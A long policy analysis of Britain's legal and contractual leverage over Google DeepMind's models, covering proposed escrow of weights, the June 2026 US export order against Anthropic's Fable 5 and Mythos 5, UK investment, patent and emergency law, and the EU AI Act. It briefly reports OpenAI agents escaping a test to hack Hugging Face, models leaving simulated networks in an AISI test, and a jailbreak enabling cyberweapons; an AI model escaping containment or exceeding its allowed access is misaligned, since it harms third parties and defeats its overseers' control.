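Britain could try to turn the same promises into a contract, starting by defining their terms. "Priority technical access" might become a duty for Google to give AISI a version of each new flagship Gemini model without safety filters at least 30 days before the model's release, and to allow AISI at least a set number of requests a day. Both sides could then tell whether Google had complied. For scientists, the contract could specify how many research groups would get each tool and how long before users elsewhere.

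Public services need a notice period to protect them against sudden withdrawal. It should last as long as the slowest important user needs to switch. If a hospital needed six months to choose, test and approve another model, 30 days' notice would leave it without a model for five months. Google should give the same notice before it retires an old version, because a hospital can't assume that the next version will behave like the one it checked.

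A continuity clause would keep the service running in the meantime. Contracts for online services often set a minimum availability. A 99.9% minimum allows almost nine hours of downtime a year, and 99% allows more than three and a half days. For AI, the contract should also reserve computing capacity. Otherwise a supplier short of chips could keep the service technically available but too slow to use. Google would charge for this, because it couldn't sell the reserved capacity to anyone else.

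A copy of Gemini held by a third party would protect Britain if Google stopped the service anyway. Software buyers sometimes arrange this through escrow, in which the supplier deposits its code with a neutral agent, who releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or abandons the product. For Gemini, the deposit would have to include the weights, the software that runs them and instructions for running it on British machines. Engineers would need to test the deposit regularly, and Google would have to renew it with each major release. A frontier model keeps its lead over free open models for only about four to ten months, so a year-old deposit might be no better than an open model Britain could download.

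This would be the hardest clause to negotiate. The weights are among Google's most valuable secrets, and each extra copy gives thieves another target. Encryption would reduce the risk, particularly if Google, the agent and the government each held part of the key. Google could then block a release by withholding its part, unless any two of the three parts were enough to unlock the copy.

Penalties would give Google a reason to comply. Britain would find it hard to prove in court what it had lost if AISI saw a model two weeks late, so the contract should fix the sum in advance. English courts will enforce such a sum unless it is out of all proportion to the interest it protects. But Alphabet is so rich that it might be willing to break the promise and pay a proportionate sum. Release of the escrow copy would probably be a stronger deterrent. Britain would also want the contract to be under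 English law and with a Google company that has substantial assets in the country. DeepMind Technologies would be a poor choice because its furniture and fittings are worth only £176,000.

Even a contract with all these terms would give Britain limited protection against the American government. Supply contracts commonly excuse a company from performing when the law forbids it, so a US order could suspend Google's duties without entitling Britain to compensation. A copy of the model already on British machines would keep working, but Google might need American permission to install it.

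## How the parent company's government can cut off access

If Google wanted to install Gemini on the British government's own machines, it might first have to ask the US Commerce Department for permission. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces American export controls. These cover goods such as chips, and also "technology", which roughly means the information someone needs to develop or use a controlled item. In June 2026 the department used these controls to bar almost every foreigner from two of Anthropic's models, and British users lost access overnight.

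### How export control can reach a model

Most American exports need no licence. A company needs one only if the rules, or a letter from the department, require it for a particular item, country or kind of user. The department can then grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. With AI models, the harder question is whether supplying one counts as an export.

Export controls apply most clearly to sending model weights abroad. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers weights the best fit for export control because they are the technology itself. If Google copied Gemini's weights from a data centre in Oregon to its UK data centre at Waltham Cross, it would be exporting them, even if they stayed on its own machines.

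Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If Google gave Gemini's weights to a British engineer in Mountain View, it would legally have exported them to Britain. The rule exempts permanent residents of the United States.

Export control is much less certain to cover remote use. Someone in Leeds who sends Gemini a question gets text back and never sees the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release of technology is a considerable stretch. The bureau wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access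 Security Act, a bill that would extend export control to remote use by foreigners, which suggests that the existing rules don't clearly cover it.

The government has two possible answers. One is that a foreign lab may gain some of the technology by training its own model on the replies, which is called distillation. Ordinary software raises a similar problem, according to Harvard Law Review. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, but the deemed-export rule doesn't cover that version.

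The other answer is that a model's replies may be controlled technology. If a model wrote a working cyberweapon for someone abroad, the reply could count as an export even though the weights stayed in California. That would justify blocking such replies. Rozenshtein points out that to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that the company's filters could not be relied on to block them.

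In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have put the weights of advanced models on the control list. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, saying it stifled American innovation. So when the Commerce Department wanted to restrict a model a year later, it had no general rule on weights to apply and wrote to the company instead.

### The order of 12 June 2026

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government sent the company a letter telling it to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had launched Fable 5, the more heavily safeguarded of the two models, three days earlier. It could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone,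 including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

This was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Egan (2026), a former State Department legal adviser, also treats the order as unprecedented in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence and takes effect without public consultation. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

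The order's legal basis looked odd once Bloomberg published the letter. The department cited a rule on military-intelligence users in a set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order applied equally to civilians in countries such as Britain. The department also cited its power to set interim controls on emerging technology. Legion Legaltech, an American company, sued on 23 June, arguing that remote use of a model is not a release. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the government had at least a plausible case.

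Even a strong legal objection would have been of little use to Britain. Anthropic obeyed the order within hours, and the department lifted it after 18 days, so a court would have had to act very fast to make any difference.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a company that both sides trusted had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way round the model's safeguards) that could make a cyberweapon work. Press reports identified the company as Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" for the export controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

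Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It also said no tester had yet found a jailbreak that worked broadly across the model's cyber abilities.

The government's quarrel with Anthropic may have played a part in the order. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply chain risk, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. But security was probably also a real concern. Less than two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI, which had no comparable feud with the Pentagon, to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request before a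 model's launch. OpenAI complied without a formal order.

### What Britain lost and how it got it back

British businesses lost the two best Claude models but could still use older ones, or buy from OpenAI or Google. This was probably an inconvenience for most of them, but it was more serious for companies whose products depended on the newest models. Key (2026) warned in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that British technology firms would fall a step behind if such bans became frequent. Ingham reported that Narayan, the AI minister, complained that the cut-off came from "a decision taken in another country".

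AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, alongside the American government and private testers. But the order contained no published exemption for foreign governments or their testers, so AISI presumably lost access to the models along with everyone else. Most of Anthropic's own staff in London would have been barred too.

Downing Street spent the weekend asking the White House for an exemption. Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*, reports that a source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* adds that the Telegraph's sources expected any relaxation to apply worldwide. Rose, Rinke and Payne, in *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*, cite three diplomats who said that leaders at that week's G7 summit discussed giving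 "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. But *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, says that nothing conclusive came of the summit.

Access to the models returned in stages, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 26 June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June after a review of the security concerns. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. Foreign partners still had no access to Mythos 5 that day, though AISI was testing it later in the month.

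Britain therefore recovered Fable 5 when everyone else did, and its lobbying had no visible effect. It did better with Mythos 5, which AISI began testing at least a month before the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The EU had negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos, lost it within days when the order came, and began testing Mythos 5 only in September. Anthropic's headquarters are in California, so Britain did not get its earlier access by hosting the company's main lab.

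Britain was also lucky that Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality. American customers lost the models too, which gave the US government a domestic reason to end the ban quickly. A company that could check nationality would have cut off only foreign users. The partial restoration of 26 June moved in that direction, with American organisations getting Mythos 5 back while allies waited. If AI companies now build nationality checks, a future ban could last much longer.

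### What the same order would do to Gemini's London staff

The American government has not issued an order like this for Gemini, so its effect on Google DeepMind can only be inferred from the Anthropic case. If the Commerce Department sent Google the same letter about a new Gemini model, most of the lab's staff in Britain, including Hassabis, would probably count as foreign nationals. So would DeepMind Technologies Limited, because the definition also covers companies incorporated outside the United States.

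Engineers who handle the model's weights would have to stop first, because access to weights is the clearest case of a release. Researchers who only send the model questions would have a stronger legal argument for continuing, but Google's lawyers would probably tell them to stop too, because Anthropic chose to comply first and argue later. Staff could keep working on older versions of Gemini and on scientific tools the letter did not name. It would be less clear whether a colleague in California could still explain to them how the new model was trained, because export rules can cover technical knowledge as well as files.

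Londoners' role in creating the model would probably make no difference. American export rules generally apply to American technology abroad, and Google, as an American company, would have to obey the letter. Google develops Gemini on its own computers and under managers in California. The legal question would be harder if a British team had trained the model in Britain on a British-owned machine.

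The size of the London office might give Britain some protection, though. The order would halt work at the headquarters of Google's main AI lab and damage one of America's most important companies. Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights could shut out researchers a company needs to fix a dangerous fault. Google would therefore have good reason to ask for a licence for its London staff, and the department to grant it.

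But a licence for Google's employees would not have to cover anyone else in Britain. AISI, the National Health Service and every British company could remain cut off while Google's engineers in Britain continued to improve the model.

### The request of September 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners only. The Financial Times reported that AISI did not get the model before the launch. Anthropic said in its announcement that only a set of American organisations had access, and that it was working with the US government to extend access in the US and abroad. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

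Politico's explanation, published two days later, was that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the American government had tested them. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the story relied on a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter. The official who gave the reason "because they're American companies" also described the request as standing policy for every new frontier model.

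That description is hard to reconcile with the case of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which AISI had tested before its public release in September, as a Cabinet Office spokesperson pointed out in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The American testers may have finished with Astra early enough for AISI to test it too, or the policy may have been newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

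The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits private lobbying by Narayan, citing the Telegraph. If that account is right, British lobbying worked in October after failing in June. In October Britain asked for early access for one government testing body, a much smaller concession than the exemption for the whole country that it had sought in June.

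Some of these events are much better established than others:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The Commerce Department barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Confirmed by Anthropic, a US official and the published letter |
| The White House refused Britain an exemption in June | Unnamed sources in the Telegraph |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from AISI | Two Politico sources; a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg |
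| AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 before its launch | Financial Times report; AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged the lack of access |
| Anthropic withheld it because of the request | Suggested by Politico; Anthropic declined to comment |
| The White House reversed the request | Telegraph report; no public confirmation from the White House or the companies |
| Narayan's lobbying brought about the reversal | Telegraph report |

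Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports the American official's confirmation of the June order. Stan reports the British official's confirmation of the September request. The Straits Times carries a Reuters story that relays the Telegraph's report of the reversal and says neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies had immediately replied.

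The Telegraph's story, if correct, means that the labs could again give AISI early access without annoying the White House, but it does not establish that any of them did. The best evidence of that would be a model card for a later release that described tests AISI had completed before the launch.

### Whether the request covered Google DeepMind

The reports from September name only OpenAI and Anthropic. However, Butcher's account of the reversal says the administration restored AISI's access to unreleased models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which would mean that the restriction had applied to Google as well.

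But Butcher was summarising a Telegraph story, and Reuters' summary of the same story referred to developers "such as OpenAI and Anthropic", which could include Google but doesn't name it. Butcher may have taken Google's name from the Telegraph, or may have listed the labs that usually work with AISI.

Google was probably included, given the wider American policy. In May the government announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In August it was finalising a security review for "closed" models, whose developers don't release the weights. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) lists Google among the main developers of such models. The official who spoke to Politico described a policy for every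 new frontier model from an American company, which would include Gemini.

The policy therefore probably applied to Google DeepMind, but it is unclear whether Google received the request or withheld a model from AISI because of it. There is no sign that the White House exempted Google because its lab is in London.

### Why the United States wants to look first

The American argument is strongest for models that are good at finding security flaws. If a new model can find an unknown flaw in a widely used operating system, anyone with access to the model can use it to find that flaw. An attacker can exploit the flaw immediately, while defenders need time to write a fix and install it on thousands of machines. A government that sees the model first can start on fixes before more people are able to find the flaw. The White House gave essentially this reason in September, when it said it wanted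 to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

In an executive order of 2 June, the government had already asked companies to voluntarily submit advanced models to it for up to 30 days before release. Chatham House reports that, after lobbying, the government had cut this period from 90 days. According to RUSI, the government would see a model before any other trusted partner, and a classified threshold would determine which models qualified.

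Some in Washington may also object to AISI's role. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argues that the United States increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. From that point of view, a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. McBride called any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

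A sceptic in Washington could also argue that every additional tester is another place where something can go wrong, citing AISI's July test, in which models went beyond the simulated networks. No official appears to have made this argument publicly.

The British government responded that the risks cross borders and no country can deal with them alone. British and American hospitals, banks and ministries use much of the same software, so a flaw that threatens one country usually threatens the other. If AISI is told late about a model's abilities, British defenders have less time to prepare. Chatham House argues that shutting out allied institutes also weakens the evidence that governments would need in a shared crisis.

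Leaving AISI out may also make American testing worse, because testers with different methods find different faults. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the treatment of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart. In June Anthropic cited AISI's work on Fable 5's safeguards in its defence against the American government.

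The restriction may also do little to keep models from hostile states. AISI does not normally hold the weights, so a spy who wanted them would do better to attack the company. According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, said in October that the leading labs could not stop an adversary state from stealing their models.

Both governments could test a model before release if the company allowed enough time. In a 30-day period before release, American testers could take the first 15 days and AISI the rest. If the Americans used all 30, AISI would get the model on launch day unless the company postponed the launch. A request with no deadline to wait until American testing is complete can therefore end AISI's early access without forbidding it. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, which suggests that losing early access is avoidable.

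### What a voluntary promise is worth against a request

Anthropic complied with the White House in September without being ordered to, so its compliance was formally voluntary, like its cooperation with AISI. But the American government had much more leverage than Britain. It had shut down Anthropic's best products three months earlier and could do so again, while Britain could only complain. RUSI writes that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded", but so far only the United States has issued such commands.

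By August Anthropic and OpenAI also needed US government approval for the lists of partners who received their most powerful cyber models, two people told CNBC. White House officials called the arrangement voluntary (The Next Web, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). If the sources are right, an official in Washington can keep a British organisation from getting a model by leaving the organisation off a list, and Britain may have no published decision to challenge.

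Google may be better placed than Anthropic to resist a government request to cut off access, because it is far larger and has avoided a public fight with the Pentagon. But it also has more to lose, including its military contract and its sales of cloud services to the government, so it might comply quietly. The events of 2026 don't show which it would do.

The case for voluntary access is that it has recovered after each interruption. The June order lasted less than three weeks, and the reported reversal in October came 17 days after Politico's story. In August, between the two, Narayan told Sandle that AISI had early access to almost every frontier model. A country that can tolerate gaps of a few weeks might reasonably accept them in return for cooperation that requires little of it.

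Even short gaps in access can do harm, because new models arrive every few months and early testing is valuable because it comes before release. AISI can no longer test Mythos 5.1 before its launch. Recovering access earlier did not protect Britain in September, because it still relied solely on the labs' goodwill. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute in this position "has no teeth" and called for mandatory testing. A legal duty to submit models would not remove American pressure, but it would let Google tell the White House that complying with its request would break British law.

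## What the host state's own law can compel

Google could not give the White House that answer today, because no British law obliges it to submit a model. Ministers have strong powers over companies, technology and property in Britain, but Parliament designed most of them to block actions such as takeovers or exports. The few that let a minister demand something apply only to what is within British jurisdiction.

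### Takeovers and transfers of technology

The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* lets a minister review a deal if they reasonably suspect that it has created, or may create, a risk to national security. The deal must be a "trigger event", meaning that someone gains control of an organisation or an asset. A buyer gains control of a company by crossing thresholds of 25%, 50% or 75% of its shares or votes, or by acquiring enough influence to shape its policy.

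Ministers cannot call in Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind for review, though it would otherwise be an obvious candidate. They can call in only deals completed on or after 12 November 2020, according to the official guidance *Check if an acquisition of an entity or asset outside the UK*. For the same reason, they cannot review DeepMind Technologies' transfer of intellectual property to another Alphabet company on 31 October 2019.

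For later deals, a minister normally has six months to act after learning of a trigger event, and at most five years after the event itself. DeepMind's merger with Google Brain in April 2023 is still within the five years. But Google announced the merger publicly, so even if it counted as a trigger event, the six months ran out that autumn.

The National Security and Investment Act could cover a future transfer of technology. It applies to trade secrets, source code, algorithms and software used in connection with activities in Britain. Patents and licences can also count, according to the government's *National Security and Investment Act guidance for the higher education and research sectors*. In July 2022 ministers used the Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company.

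The law is harder to apply to a transfer within Google, because someone has to gain control. Under section 9, a person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right that lets them use it, or direct its use, to a greater extent than before. Google already pays for DeepMind's research and decides what to do with the results. If Google LLC took formal ownership of a London patent, its lawyers could argue that it had gained no new control. The law would apply more easily to a transfer of DeepMind Technologies' shares to an American company, because the new holder's direct stake would rise from zero to 100%. The minister would still have to explain why moving a company within Alphabet endangered the country.

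The British government has been paying more attention to technology that leaves the country. *National Security and Investment market guidance May 2024* records that it added advice on British investment abroad that year. The law firm Ashurst's *Quickguide UK national security and investment control regime* says such an investment may fall under the National Security and Investment Act if it involves a transfer of technology, intellectual property and expertise. Ministers may not hear of such a deal in time, though. Buyers of companies in 17 sensitive fields, including AI, must notify the government, but Imperial College London's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* explains that buyers of assets alone need not.

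Once a review has begun, ministers can issue an interim order stopping the parties from acting on the deal, according to *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, a briefing note by the law firm Ashfords. A final order can block the deal, unwind it or attach conditions. A company that disobeys risks a fine of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover, which for Alphabet would be about $17.5 billion, based on 2024 revenue of roughly $350 billion.

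Ministers might be able to use that threat to make Google keep a research group or a set of patents in Britain as a condition of a reorganisation. But they can only impose such a condition on a deal. When Google trains a new version of Gemini for itself, nobody acquires anything, so there is no trigger event to review.

### Export licences, patents and emergencies

Britain could in theory use export controls to stop a discovery made in London from being sent abroad. The Export Control Act 2002 lets ministers forbid transfers of technology abroad, including by email or upload. Suppose a team at Google DeepMind's London headquarters found a much cheaper way to train models, and ministers wanted to keep it from Google's headquarters in Mountain View. They would have to add the method to the control list, which mostly covers military items and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military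 applications. They would also have to make an exception to the general licence that lets exporters send most dual-use items to the United States. Section 8 of the Act protects the ordinary communication of scientific research unless a restriction is necessary.

The export ban would hurt the London team first, since its members share code and computers with colleagues in California and could hardly work without sending technology there. Google could avoid the ban in future by giving such projects to its staff in California. The ban also couldn't bring files held abroad into the country.

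The Patents Act 1977 comes closer to a right of use. Under section 55, a government department, or anyone it authorises in writing, can use a patented invention "for the services of the Crown" without the owner's consent. The department must pay, and a court sets the terms if the two sides can't agree. Governments have used this power. In 1965 the House of Lords ruled, under an earlier version of the law, that the Ministry of Health could supply National Health Service hospitals with imported copies of an antibiotic on which Pfizer held the patent.

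A department could therefore train its own model using a method that DeepMind had patented in Britain. That might help the fifty researchers who left Google to work for the government, since Google could not use the patent to stop them. But Google protects Gemini's weights by keeping them secret, and section 55 doesn't require anyone to hand over secrets. Crown use also doesn't depend on hosting a lab, because it applies equally to a British patent owned by a company in San Francisco.

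Ministers' widest powers are in Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Ministers can make regulations that requisition or confiscate property, with or without compensation, if an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or if war or terrorism threatens serious damage to security. The need must be urgent, existing law must be inadequate, and the measures must be proportionate. Parliament has to approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. The government did not use these powers even during the Covid pandemic.

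The loss of an AI model could qualify if it stopped hospitals from treating patients or cut off electricity. The loss in June 2026 did neither, so the Anthropic ban would probably have failed the test. That could change as essential services come to rely on such models.

Recent proposals would mostly help ministers block AI. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports that peers called in September for new emergency powers such as a "kill switch" for dangerous systems. In August the government proposed a power to make companies in sectors such as energy, water and health stop using a particular technology supplier. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, reports that the proposal adapts the powers Britain used against Huawei equipment in its 5G networks, and that ministers could use it without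 naming the supplier. A minister could use such a power to threaten Google's sales, but not to make Google supply anything.

### An order to hand over Gemini's weights

Suppose Washington had cut Britain off from Gemini, hospital systems were failing, and ministers used emergency regulations to order DeepMind Technologies Limited to hand over the weights within 24 hours. The company owns almost no equipment, so its directors could probably reply truthfully that it did not have the files.

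Ministers would then have to extend the order to Google UK Limited, which probably employs many of the staff, and to the engineers themselves. The engineers can work with the weights only through accounts on Google's systems, and Google can close any of these accounts from California. Permission to run a model need not include permission to copy it to an outside disk, and a careful company would require a second person to approve the copying.

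Copying the file would not take long. A model the size of Kimi K3 fills about 2.8 × 10¹² bytes. Over a connection that carries 10 billion bits a second, the sum is:

2.8 × 10¹² × 8 ÷ 10¹⁰ ≈ 2,240 seconds, or about 37 minutes

An engineer with the right permissions could do it in about an hour. But 24 hours' notice would give Google ample time to remove those permissions, and an order without notice would work only if officials knew exactly who had them.

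Officials might instead look for a copy of the weights in the country. Google may run Gemini at its Waltham Cross data centre, in which case the weights are sometimes there. A well-run company encrypts the stored files and keeps the keys elsewhere. The chips running the model hold the weights in usable form, but their memory is lost when the power goes off, so unplugging the machines to seize them would destroy the only readable copy in the building.

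American law would also obstruct the transfer. The Commerce Department could forbid it with a letter like the one it sent Anthropic. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime to take a trade secret without authority for the benefit of a foreign government, punishable by up to 15 years in prison. An engineer acting under a British order might have a good defence, but would have to consider the risk of prosecution before any later trip to the United States.

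Google would probably respond first by suspending its London staff's access to unreleased models. It could also challenge the regulations in the High Court, or withdraw Gemini and other services from Britain. Apple took a milder step of this kind in February 2025, after the British government had reportedly ordered it to provide access to encrypted backups. It withdrew its strongest encryption option from British users rather than build a way in. The American government took Apple's side, and that August its director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand.

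At best, ministers would have a copy of Gemini that stayed ahead of free models for perhaps four to ten months. They would probably also lose the lab, and Anthropic and OpenAI would reconsider expanding in London.

An order is much more likely to get information out of people. A researcher in London can describe what an unreleased model did in testing, and a manager can produce the documents. The National Security and Investment Act already lets ministers demand information and summon witnesses when reviewing a deal, but AISI has no comparable power when examining a model.

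### The frontier AI law Britain has not passed

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), reports that the government had not introduced such a law by October 2026. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers the power to make regulations on AI safety, mainly to deal with illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used it.

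For a long time ministers showed little interest in giving AISI legal powers. When an MP asked about this in July 2025, the technology minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). This approach suits a hospital regulator checking a diagnostic tool, but it is of little help to a tester who wants to see a general-purpose model before anybody uses it.

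The pressure grew in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In a September letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Ten days later, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights described the law as patchy and complained that developers were too free to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems.

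Narayan's answer in October was "We will legislate wherever necessary" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). On the same day, Narayan told Parliament that the government had been working with the labs and the American government to retain AISI's access to models before release (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). AISI was now testing the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon, which Google was still restricting at the start of that month. That is good evidence that AISI got Google's most powerful model before the general public. But Narayan attributed this access to talks that included the American government, and Britain had no law to compel it if those talks had failed.

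A week later, on 19 October, the government proposed something closer to a legal power when it tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the aim is to understand how AI-related cyber incidents occur and stop them from happening again, and that regulations and consultation will follow. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) interprets the amendment much more broadly, as allowing ministers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them to test their own models and penalise those that refuse.

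Even on Smith's reading, the law would not impose a general duty to submit models before release. It would cover a developer as a critical supplier, for instance because an energy company used its model. A developer usually becomes a supplier after its model has gone on sale, although regulations might also cover the next model from an existing supplier. The law would apply to Anthropic and Google in the same way, whichever had its headquarters in London.

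A month after the amendment, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten remaining gaps in British AI law, including the lack of statutory powers to access models or halt a release. The committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, or that a company will act when AISI considers a risk more serious than the company does.

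In early December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, called on developers to let independent researchers examine advanced models before their commercial release. The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring such tests, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it regulated alone. The government wants to agree common safeguards with other countries during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. No current government draft would require pre-release testing of frontier models in general.

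Reynolds has reason to worry about losing access. In two pilot programmes, British officials used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities across 18 departments. They would also lose that tool if a company withdrew its models. Smith also cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States.

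Those figures only partly support him. Britain had no frontier AI law, so something else must explain its 7%. If Britain and the EU are otherwise similar markets, the EU's extra regulation accounts for about four more delayed or missing releases in every hundred. The figures also don't distinguish a week's delay from a model that never arrives, a difference that matters a good deal to a hospital. And Britain's regulatory restraint didn't protect it in June 2026, when it lost two Anthropic models because of an American decision.

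### What the European Union can demand

The EU already has legal powers over frontier models that don't depend on where the lab is. Its AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including one established outside the EU (Article 2). The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the law through its AI Office.

| Article | Power or duty | Main limit |
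|---|---|---|
| 51 and 52 | Classify a model as posing "systemic risk"; the law presumes this above 10²⁵ training operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks | The developer can contest the classification |
| 55 | Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | The developer runs the tests |
| 91 | The Commission can demand documents and information | It must give its legal basis and purpose |
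| 92 | The Commission or its chosen experts can evaluate a model, through an online connection or other means, including source code | Only if the documents are insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks |
| 93 | The Commission can require fixes, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Covers only the EU market |
| 101 | The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Smaller than the 5% maximum in Britain's investment law |

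The developers' duties began on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make models that were on sale before August 2025 comply. Based on its 2024 revenue, Alphabet's maximum fine would be about $10.5 billion.

The threshold is already a poor guide to how capable a model is. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 is above it and the far more capable Kimi K2.5 is below it. The Commission can still classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it has to make the case itself.

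Four months is too short to judge how firmly the Commission will use these powers. Europe's cybersecurity agency got Mythos 5 later than AISI, which had no legal powers. This suggests that a good relationship can bring access sooner than a law can, though it doesn't test Article 92 because the agency is separate from the AI Office.

European law is also weakest before a model's release, when AISI's access is most valuable. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Google has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for a safety report at about the time of release. The Commission can demand to examine a Gemini model once Google sells it in Europe, but it has no clear right to test the model a month earlier.

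A large market still gives a state firmer legal rights than a local lab does. The Commission can fine Google for refusing an evaluation, while AISI can only rely on a memorandum. The Commission's power also covers OpenAI and Anthropic, and it would remain even if every AI company closed its European offices. It is effective because Google wants to sell to the EU's some 450 million people. Britain has about 69 million, so a company would lose much less by holding a model back from Britain than from the EU.

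Neither arrangement deals with an American order. If the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using a new Gemini model, Google would have to choose between a European fine and an American prosecution. It would probably obey the order and withdraw the model from Europe. The Commission would then have little left to evaluate, and its powers don't give European hospitals the right to keep using a model that Google stops selling.

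Parliament could require any company whose staff develop or use a frontier model in Britain to let AISI examine the model there, even if the company hasn't put it on sale. This would give AISI more access to Google DeepMind than to a lab with only a sales office in London, so hosting the headquarters would give Britain a legal advantage that a large market alone couldn't easily provide. The Commons committee's list of gaps includes controls on how companies use models internally before release.

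Google could respond by moving the sensitive work to California. It would be more likely to do so if inspections were slow or leaked secrets, and less likely if they were quick and found faults Google had missed. Google might therefore tolerate a law requiring a few weeks of testing by AISI, on terms it already accepts voluntarily, but not one demanding the weights.

### What happened when the Dutch took control at Nexperia

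The Netherlands went much further in 2025 with Nexperia, a Nijmegen company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. The Dutch government feared that Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production out of Europe.

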